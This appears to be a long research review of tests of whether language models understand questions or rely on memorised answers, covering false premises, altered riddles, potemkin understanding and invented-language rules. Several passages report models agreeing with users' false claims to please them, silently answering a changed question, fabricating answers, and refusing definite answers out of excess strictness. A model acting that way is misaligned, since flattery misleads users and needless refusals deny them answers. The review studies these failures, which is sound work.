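A high score with few false alarms is good evidence that a model noticed the problem, regardless of how its developers trained it to speak up. But a low score could mean either that the model didn't notice the problem or that it noticed and didn't say so.

GPT-5.5's results allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. It clearly rejected 34 BullshitBench questions, 57 fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and partly challenged another 39. That leaves 27 in which it may have noticed nothing. If every partial challenge counts as noticing, the two models differ by at most 27 questions in what they notice, so at least 30 of the 57 reflect a difference in manner. This estimate overstates what GPT-5.5 noticed if some of its partial challenges addressed side issues and missed the main flaw.

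How a user phrases a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues, models agreed with more false claims as users became more insistent, although the claims and the models' knowledge of them stayed the same. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small model, on 25 facts, presenting a falsehood about each in five ways. The model tended to correct a falsehood when the question was about it and to accept it when the question merely assumed it. It correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

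Routine tasks seem to have a similar effect. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) placed 300 false premises inside ordinary requests and found that the task format made models less likely to correct them. One request was to compare Gemini 4.5 and GPT-6.5, two AI models that did not exist. That example has a weakness, because a model can't know from its training text which products came out after the text was collected.

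In other cases, models fail to notice that a question makes no sense. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested small models on 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions, all from a Reddit forum. When asked outright whether a question was sound, four of the models scored 0.64 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and one did worse than guessing. Politeness can't explain these scores, because the models were explicitly invited to object. But the questions were difficult, and the models may have lacked the facts they needed to judge them.

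Small models also differ a lot from one another. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined one that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69 percent of 110 questions with false premises, such as those about things that don't exist, while comparable models did so at least 42 percentage points less often. The same model wrongly refused only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions.

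Gostev concludes from Anthropic's lead that developers can train models to detect nonsense. Ashita Orbis attributes the lead to Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from agreeing with users just to please them. In an internal Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80 percent of false premises, compared with 57 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of extracts from the company's report on Mythos Preview. Training of this kind could make a model examine questions more carefully, or just make it more willing to voice doubts it already had. Claude's rise from 43 to 91 percent probably includes some of both. An experimenter could estimate how much each contributed by asking the older and newer models directly whether each question makes sense, with real but strange-sounding jargon as a control. If the older model did nearly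 as well as the newer one, most of the improvement would be in willingness to voice doubts.

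## How can a recalled answer be told from one that was worked out?

Unlike a nonsense question, a famous riddle has a right answer, which may appear many times in a model's training data. A model that solves the riddle may therefore have worked out the answer or recalled it. Testers can tell which by changing one detail so that the well-known answer becomes wrong.

### Sentence pairs that differ by a word

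The Winograd Schema Challenge, the test with the tree and the roof, is of this kind. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. He gave a fuller account in 2012 with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis, who later questioned GPT-3 about muses and lobsters. In their best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The sentence pairs are named after Terry Winograd, who used one in the early 1970s.

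Levesque objected that the Turing test rewards deception. A machine taking a Winograd test doesn't have to pretend to be a person, and it can't joke or change the subject, because it has to choose between two answers that anyone can mark. Pairing the sentences also exposes crude shortcuts. A program that always chooses the trophy gets one sentence in each pair right, so it scores 50 percent on single sentences but zero if only complete pairs count. A program that guesses gets 25 percent of the pairs.

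Some pairs are easier than they look. The designers warned, for example, against a sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program can answer without using the rest of the sentence.

In a 2016 contest, the best program chose correctly 58 percent of the time. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used language models to calculate which sentence was more probable. This raised the score to 64 percent. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the neural network RoBERTa on about 40,000 similar sentences. It then scored 90 percent on the original ones, close to human performance.

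This did not show that RoBERTa worked from the meaning of the sentences. It had been trained on thousands of similar ones, and the originals had been on the web for years. In Elazar's experiment, RoBERTa also often chose the expected answer even when the sentence made no sense. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Vid Kocijan and others accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense.

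Most Winograd sentences have no famous answer, so a wrong choice could have many causes. An altered riddle allows a more specific prediction, because a model that relies on memory should give the original riddle's answer, which is now wrong.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton, reported results for 30 pairs of riddles in June 2026. The cowboy riddle they gave the models involves a single night and a horse called Sunday. In the altered version, the cowboy simply leaves on Monday.

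The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, using a new conversation each time, and collected 5,400 replies. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the replies, and its marks closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. The researchers also had 100 people each answer six of the questions on paper, with no time limit.

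The models answered 84.9 percent of the original riddles correctly and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People answered 50.5 percent of the originals correctly and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. The human scores make it unlikely that the models did worse on the altered riddles because those were badly written or harder.

A correct answer can still be a recalled one. Fascendini and colleagues gave credit for any logically valid answer, so a model could be marked correct for saying that the cowboy rode in on a horse named Sunday and left on a Monday. They therefore also recorded whether each explanation relied on a trick or took the question literally. The models used a trick in about half of their replies to altered riddles, while people used one in 12 percent of theirs. Of the models' wrong answers to these riddles, 91 percent involved a trick that the question no longer needed.

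The comparison with people has a weakness because the researchers discarded eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles the models knew. The human scores therefore leave out people who knew the riddle, and those people might also have missed the change.

The wording of some altered riddles can also suggest a trick. One describes a boat filled with people, with more than a single person on board, and asks how that is possible. Nobody would normally ask this, so a reader may reasonably suspect a catch. But people who saw the same wording usually gave the plain answer.

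### The memorisation check

To find out whether memory caused the errors, Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model had memorized each riddle by giving it the first 40 percent of the words and asking for the rest. In a pilot, 20 percent was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60 percent left little to complete except stock phrases such as "How is that possible?"

They scored each completion from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as nearly word for word. The table shows the percentage of the 30 riddles that each model completed nearly word for word, and its percentage accuracy on both versions.

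| Model | Riddles completed nearly word for word | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 98 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 75 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 | 74 | 51 |

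The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Models that had memorised more riddles also solved more of the originals, but that alone proves little, since a stronger model might both remember more and reason better. Better reasoning would not explain the worse results on altered riddles, because it should help with those too.

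An improvement in recall of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the recall scores typically vary, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for an original riddle and by 0.76 for an altered one. An 85 percent chance of solving an original riddle would rise to about 89 percent, and a 50 percent chance of solving an altered one would fall to about 43 percent. The calculation accounted for differences in model ability and riddle difficulty, so neither can easily explain the reversal.

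The effect is moderate, partly because word-for-word recall is a narrow measure of memory. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles, which suggests that it had learned them, but it completed only one nearly word for word. A model might also recall a riddle's answer but not its text.

A memorised answer doesn't have to determine a model's reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86 percent of the altered versions, compared with 35 percent for Opus. It used a trick in about 3 percent of its replies to altered riddles, while every other model did so in more than a third.

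Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the models used reasoning mode, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long reasoning kept exceeding a time limit. They ran the others on default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned by default, that could account for some of its lead.

### How much of the failure is memory?

A model can fail an altered puzzle because it is bad at arithmetic. To test for this, Malek and colleagues rewrote a puzzle about chameleons to be about football fans. Their full set had 97 puzzles, each altered to make the answer obvious. GPT-4o solved 75 percent of the originals but only 20 percent of the altered versions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better, solving 88 percent of the originals and 74 percent of the altered versions.

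They disguised 64 of the altered puzzles in the same way as the one about the chameleons. Every model did better on the disguised versions:

| Model | Altered puzzles correct (%) | Disguised versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 75 | 80 |

The difference between the columns estimates how much the familiar wording lowered performance. GPT-4o got 67 percent of the altered puzzles wrong, and disguising them cut that by 19 percentage points, a little over a quarter of its errors. o3 solved about three more puzzles when they were disguised. Most of the errors therefore remained after the familiar story was removed.

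Memory could still have caused some of the remaining errors. The football fans change sides in pairs just as the chameleons change colour, so a model could retrieve the old proof from the puzzle's form despite the new story. On the other hand, language models drafted the disguised versions, which people then checked and sometimes edited, and this may have made the questions clearer. If so, the disguise would make the effect of memory look larger than it is.

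Reading the solutions gives more direct evidence. Four people checked them for assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. They found such material in 38 of o1's 97 solutions and in 80 of those by Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. In 22 cases o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the wrong answer. In six others it reached the right answer despite the borrowed material, as it did with the chameleons.

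*Phantom Recall*, the 2025 test by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, contains 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Three people marked the commercial models' answers. The best of these models, o3, solved 60 percent, and GPT-4o solved 30 percent.

Some of these alterations add a new trick, which makes errors harder to interpret. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen. The altered version is set on a hot, rainy day, and the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A model that says the river is frozen has ignored the weather, but if it just doesn't think of a bald dog, it has failed to solve a new riddle. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later rewrote this and 42 other open-ended questions to narrow the possible answers. For this riddle, they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more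 likely.

### Typing errors and reasonable bets

A model might detect the changed detail and treat it as the user's mistake. People often do this, and an assistant that took every slip literally would be annoying. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this explanation with 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. The gap closes at 130 kilometres an hour, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

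OpenAI's o1 solved 86 percent of the original problems and 30 percent of the altered ones. The researchers then added a notice that the problems contained no mistakes and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41 percent, closing 11 points of the 56-point gap. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, gained only about 4 points.

The notice raised Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the altered problems from 21 to 32 percent but lowered its score on the originals from 82 to 44 percent. Models had become too strict about wording. For instance, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and refused to give a definite answer.

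Yan and colleagues also tried showing the model the original problem and its solution before the altered one, which made the difference easy to see. With both this and the notice, o1 reached 49 percent. The 32 problems that had no solution, like the one about the cars, were the hardest. No model recognised more than 15 percent of these without help. With the notice and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13 to 58 percent, but DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3 to 11 percent.

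These results weaken the typing-error explanation but don't quite refute it, because a model can also treat the notice as a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The altered version stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. In its written reasoning, the model dismissed this statement as a typing error, and it solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

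When a question seems to contain a mistake, a good response answers it as written and mentions the usual version. For the cars, the response could be that they will never meet, but that if the user meant they were driving towards each other, the answer is 2.3 hours. A silent correction, whatever its cause, leaves the user with the answer to a different question. Tests should allow responses that cover both versions, but Fascendini and colleagues discouraged them by asking for one definitive answer.

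A related objection is that it is reasonable for the model to expect a trick, because nearly every text that begins like the cowboy riddle is a real riddle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether this is called pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the model has not checked whether the question needs a trick.

Their reply is right, but the objection has a more basic problem. The model has the whole question, and the word "Monday" settles which version it is. If 999 of every 1,000 questions that begin with a cowboy riding into town on Sunday were the genuine riddle, someone who had read only the beginning should bet on the trick. After reading the ending, the only uncertainty left is whether the user meant to write "Sunday", which brings back the typing-error explanation. A habit of ignoring the ending might give good answers on average, but the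 replies would not depend on the question's full wording.

If the betting explanation is right, and a model expects the usual version of a problem because altered ones are rare, then showing it several altered problems should change its expectation. Yan and colleagues gave models five altered problems with solutions before the one to be solved. Accuracy rose from 30 to 44 percent for o1, from 27 to 38 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23 to 28 for DeepSeek-R1. Expectations evidently matter, but even after five examples o1 scored more than 40 points lower than on the original problems.

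### Does reasoning mode help?

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more chances to use the changed detail, but also more chances to return to the familiar solution. The studies from 2025 conflict on which effect is stronger. In the *Phantom Recall* test, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. But the two are different models, so o3's advantage may not come from reasoning alone.

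Jang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running some models with reasoning switched on and off. On 80 altered puzzles, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 68 to 37 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73 to 53 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66 percent either way. The 80 puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so a weakness on one idea could affect a model's results on several puzzles.

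One of the puzzles alters a medieval problem about rabbits that breed every month. The solution to the original is the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning answered correctly, but the reasoning model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" in its written steps and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

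To separate such cases from ones in which a model had missed the condition, Jang and colleagues had another language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution took account of it, and counted only the solutions that did. Qwen3-32B still answered 74 percent of these puzzles correctly without reasoning and 38 percent with it. In its wrong answers, the model had considered the condition but then reverted to the familiar solution. Another model's judgement that a solution reflects the condition is imperfect evidence, but the difference is large.

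When researchers forced Qwen3-32B to stop reasoning early and answer, its accuracy rose from 30 to 51 percent on altered problems from a difficult American mathematics competition but fell from 73 to 29 percent on the original problems. A user can't know whether stopping early will help without knowing whether the problem has been altered.

These results are for models from early 2025. The version of Claude in this comparison is several generations old, and developers have since changed how they train models to reason.

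### Late 2026 models with reasoning on

More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the strongest of late 2026, at their highest reasoning settings. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. In one family, each question shows coloured lettering and asks for the colours of certain letters, such as the third letter of every word or all the vowels. More than half of the questions include an image.

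Each model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers on a single try. The stricter score asks how likely a model is to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in total. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

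where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The result is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so one slip in 24 tries reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure, which requires a model to be right 16 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98 and 92 percent, while Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, had 93 and 74 percent. Some decline is inevitable, since a model with an independent 97 percent chance of being right each time would succeed on only 61 percent of families (0.97 to the power of 16). The top models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions.

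Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one question was a poor predictor of failing the others in its family. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, it usually made errors on only one of the four questions, which suggests that it had the necessary skill but some detail of that question or its image caused the errors. Models from different companies often failed on the same question, so these errors were not just random.

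This tests understanding in the working sense, but it provides less evidence about memorised answers. Kelly and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers of all 18 models, and 73 percent were errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects. In another 8 percent, the tested model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, for example by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after a key condition had changed.

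Recalled answers therefore still occurred in late 2026 with reasoning on, but the 8 percent is a share of wrong answers, not the rate at which models fail altered riddles. Most of the questions test skills like counting, sorting or reading a chart, and have no famous version that a model could confuse them with. The figure also includes several small models that made far more errors than the leading ones. The model that labeled the cause of each error was one of those being tested, though a second model chose the same cause in 84 percent of cases.

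Reasoning generally helped on this test. In the 18 families on language and everyday reasoning, the highest reasoning setting raised the stricter score of Gemini 4 Argon from 53 to 89 percent and that of GPT-6.2 Sol from 60 to 84. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 89 percent at both settings. These scores may not show progress since the experiments of Jang and colleagues, because all of their puzzles were designed to make a familiar solution fail, and few in this test were. On questions about images, extra reasoning made little difference for most models.

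People correctly answered 91 percent of a sample containing one question from each family. The best models thus did better than a typical person on a single try, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved and kept only those that some earlier model got wrong at least once. Nobody tested whether people would stay correct across repeats and variants. Because the questions were selected this way, a score of 86 percent does not measure how reliable these models are on ordinary questions.

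Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private so that later models can't train on them. A new test of altered riddles would need the same precaution. An experimenter could write fresh alterations, include disguised versions as a control, check which original riddles the model had memorised, and run the same model with reasoning on and off. If reasoning had solved the problem, the model with reasoning on would do equally well on altered and disguised versions, and having memorised a riddle would no longer lower its chance of answering the altered one.

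## Does a model that can state a rule also follow it?

Asking for an explanation is an easy way to test a model, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggested, but it works only if the model follows the rules it states. Thousands of web pages define a haiku, and a model can memorise a definition as easily as a riddle. Two research findings seem to conflict. Models often fail to apply concepts they have just defined correctly, yet they can sometimes read and follow the rules of a language nobody has used.

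### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange with GPT-4o about rhyme. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of its third line. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled in "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they do not.

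A teacher wouldn't expect a student to do this, and exams depend on that expectation. An exam can include only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

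In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives 1 for every text it counts as valid and 0 for every other text. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation can answer without a mistake:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every keystone question correctly even though its interpretation of the concept, f, differs from the correct one, f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

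Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct one), three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines at all. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then enough for a keystone, because only people with the correct idea will say no. But suppose a model accepts any three lines with 17 syllables in total. It passes the test because the 5-8-5 poem has 18, yet it would wrongly accept a poem of 7, 5 and 5.

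To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models first defined each concept, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then had to classify, produce and edit examples of the concepts. For instance, they had to decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme), create a game in which one player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and fill a gap in a poem to make it a haiku.

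The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. Guessing would get half of the classifications right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong classifications, which gives guessing a rate of 100 percent. GPT-4o's rate of 53 percent therefore means it misclassified 26 or 27 of every 100 examples.

| Potemkin rate (%) | Classify (doubled) | Produce | Edit |
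|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 39 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | 41 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 57 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 66 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 55 | 40 | 40 |

In one failure that Mancoridis and colleagues report, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. When then asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave one that didn't work, although any number between 5 and 9 would have.

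DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, was better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying but much worse at editing. All seven models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current models' rates.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that gets examples wrong may have a mistaken but stable idea of the concept, like the person who expects eight syllables, or it may have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was an example. If a model has a stable idea of slant rhymes and offers "time" and "mine" as one, it should later accept them as one, even if its idea is wrong.

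The score is again double the share of disagreements, so that guessing would score 100 percent. GPT-4o scored 64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61, so each contradicted itself in about three cases out of ten. The reasoning models scored much lower: 16 for o1-mini, 4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 for o3-mini. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 9 without reasoning. A model with a low score is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong.

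A broader version of the procedure needs no human judges. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions and answers each one twice, once correctly and once with a deliberate small error. It then marks its own answers. A mark counts as a potemkin if it conflicts with the kind of answer the model was supposed to write. On average, about 31 percent of the marks were inconsistent, which gives a potemkin rate of 62 percent because the rate is doubled.

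One model, for example, answered a question about second cousins correctly and then made up a question about how two people are related. One person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model answered that the two people are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The answer was correct, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people.

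Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on misunderstanding. They argue that whenever the model's answer and mark conflict, at least one is mistaken, and that the rate leaves out wrong answers the model marks as right. But a conflict can also come from a slip in arithmetic or a deliberate error too small to notice, rather than a misunderstood concept. A model that marks every answer as right will have a rate of 100 percent if correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Lenient marking could therefore partly explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's 86 percent. It could also partly explain why o3-mini scored 66 percent here, even though it was almost always consistent about its own examples.

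### How unlike people are these errors?

The argument about exams assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this plainly wrong. Students memorise definitions to pass exams and then can't apply them, and many people can give examples of a concept they couldn't define. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people would fail overall.

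Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. To test psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label them. Whether a short post shows the sunk cost fallacy, for example, is partly a matter of opinion. The LessWrong post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, based on a guess that people would make fewer errors.

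The post also objects to the doubling and halves every figure in the table. Halving is right for classification but apparently not for the other two tasks, since the paper describes doubling only where a guesser would be right half the time. The reported standard errors fit this reading. Each model produced about 30 examples, and a 40 percent error rate in a sample that size has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which matches the paper. If the researchers had doubled a 20 percent rate, the standard error would be about 15 points. The models therefore got roughly 28 percent of the classifications and 40 percent of the other tasks wrong.

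Another objection is that a definition alone is too easy to be a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by also requiring up to four correct classifications, then checking whether a model got ten more right. The share that did so rose from 19 percent with the definition alone to 40 percent with four classifications. They call this gain modest, but ten in a row is a hard standard, which someone who is right 90 percent of the time would meet in only 35 percent of attempts. By that measure, a few correct applications are considerably more informative about a model than a correct definition is.

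### Following the rules of an invented language

In October 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues reported tests that used invented languages. A model can recite the definition of a haiku from memory, but it has to get a newly invented rule from the prompt. The researchers chose rules for which superficial word patterns would usually give the wrong output, to challenge the claim, associated with the phrase "stochastic parrot", that language models only reproduce such patterns.

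The experiment used five model settings: GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and with reasoning off, OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 without instruction training. Each setting produced 50 separate outputs for each of seven rules. The prompts contained no correct outputs, and most rules came in three slightly different wordings.

The simplest test checks whether a model only echoes unusual text from its prompt. One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "vf" and "qj", and asked for a story in a language whose words are made from them. Another gave the same list but asked for a story in English. If the models were only echoing the list, the pairs would have appeared about as often after either prompt. In GPT-4o's stories, the listed pairs typically made up 57 percent of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 0.2 percent after the second. Qwen with reasoning and OLMo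 showed a similar contrast, but for Llama the difference was small enough to be chance.

Another rule adds an irrelevant verb to every clause and marks that verb with the ending "-qw". In a stricter version, the added verb must also be unrelated in meaning to the real one, whereas neighbouring words in ordinary text usually have related meanings. In all five settings, the added verbs were less closely related to the real ones under the stricter rule, but the outputs often broke other parts of it. For example, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", where "sleep" is suitably unrelated but the ending is on "loved".

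The most difficult rule describes a language written in digits and punctuation. The task is to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The digit 3 stands for a pronoun, 8 for a cat, 7 for a father and 9 for the verb "to be". Adding 5 makes a person female or a verb past tense. A 4 marks possession after a pronoun, and a 6 marks it after any other word. After the verb, an exclamation mark means happy and a hash sign means sad. Zero replaces the space between words, and a dash ends the sentence.

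| Her | mother's | cat | was happy | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 354 | 756 | 8 | 95! | - |

With zeros between the words, the first sentence becomes 354075608095!- and the same rules turn the second into 3408607095#-. The prompt spells out its numbers as words, so a model can't copy the digits from it.

Qwen with reasoning on sometimes produced exactly this answer. Choosing 26 symbols at random from the 13 available would match it about once in 10^29 attempts, and Zimmerman and colleagues did not find the answer when they searched eight large collections of training text. A model that produces the full string must therefore have used the rules it read.

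The other settings did much worse. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the typical output scored 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen's failures are hard to interpret because it sometimes reached the length limit while still reasoning, before it gave an answer.

In an easier translation task with letters, outputs from all five settings were closer to the correct answer than random strings were. A model could achieve this just by copying, because the correct answer contains a name and word stems from the prompt. The digit language provides better evidence because it rules out copying.

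Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models do some rule-following that superficial patterns can't explain. They do not claim that models understand as people do, or that the tests demonstrate reasoning. When a model fails, they can't tell whether it never represented the rule or had trouble producing such unfamiliar text. They also can't fully rule out contamination. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of one rule weeks after they had tried it.

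This is compatible with the potemkin results. Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often a correct definition fails to predict correct use, while Zimmerman and colleagues needed to find only some successes that surface patterns could not produce. Models in the potemkin study produced a valid example about 60 percent of the time, which would count as plenty of rule-following by the second standard. In the digit language, even the best model was often wrong. A model that can follow a rule may not do so reliably, and a user who has just received a correct explanation needs it to.

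### When the new rule competes with a familiar one

The digit language is unfamiliar, but it has no well-known translation that a model could give instead. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite case by telling 18 models to redefine famous constants and units. A prompt might set π to 500 and ask for its first digit, for π multiplied by 3, or for the surface area of the Earth. Other prompts replaced one constant with another, for example π with Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. The paper calls an answer "anchored" if it would have been correct before the redefinition but was wrong after it.

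Every model gave some anchored answers, and larger models often gave more. The table shows results for Llama models on the hardest questions about 15 constants, each replaced by another of very different magnitude.

| Llama model | Correct without redefinition (%) | Anchored after redefinition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 53 | 20 |
| 70 billion | 80 | 33 |
| 405 billion | 73 | 53 |

A model can only fall back on an answer it knows, so larger models have more opportunities to do it. But this doesn't explain the whole increase, because the largest model gave fewer correct answers than the middle one before the redefinition and more anchored answers after it. The exact differences mean little, though, since 53 percent of 15 questions is only eight answers. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, but showing them worked examples with redefined values helped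 many of them.

The hardest questions are also flawed because their redefinitions can be read in two ways. If setting π to 500 only gives the symbol a new value, the Earth stays the same size and the familiar area of 510 million square kilometres is still correct. If the new value belongs in the formula 4πr², the area becomes about 81 billion square kilometres. Another condition sets π to −10, which would give the Earth a negative area under the second reading. Stringli and colleagues count the familiar answer as an error, but a careful person might give it too.

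Asking for the first digit of π leaves much less room for dispute. When the redefinition assigned an unrealistic value, the largest Llama model gave no anchored answers to such questions if it could reply freely. With swapped constants, it anchored on 27 percent of them. Stringli and colleagues did not test people. They cite earlier work in which people solved similar tasks perfectly, but admit that the harder cases take some effort. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier.

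As with altered puzzles, a familiar answer can override an instruction that a model is able to follow. A test that uses an invented language may therefore make models look more dependable than they are, because no familiar answer competes with the rule. In daily use, people often give models slight variations on well-known rules, such as a house rule in chess or an unusual clause in a standard contract.

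### Answers that nobody had written down

New mathematics offers another way to rule out retrieval, because a model can't have memorised a proof that did not exist. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis said that in the worst case it must remain at least some fixed fraction of n. Refuting it requires a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, as the square root of n does.

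Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a separate refutation, whose core algorithm was found by an internal Claude model without human input.

A model that only repeated the usual material on this subject would have treated the hypothesis as plausible, because many published results assumed it was true. As in an altered riddle, the familiar answer was wrong, but here there was no known correct answer to retrieve. The computer check also rules out the kind of luck o1 had with the chameleons, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. A remembered proof of a similar theorem would fail too, because Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the exact statement given. People still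 have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

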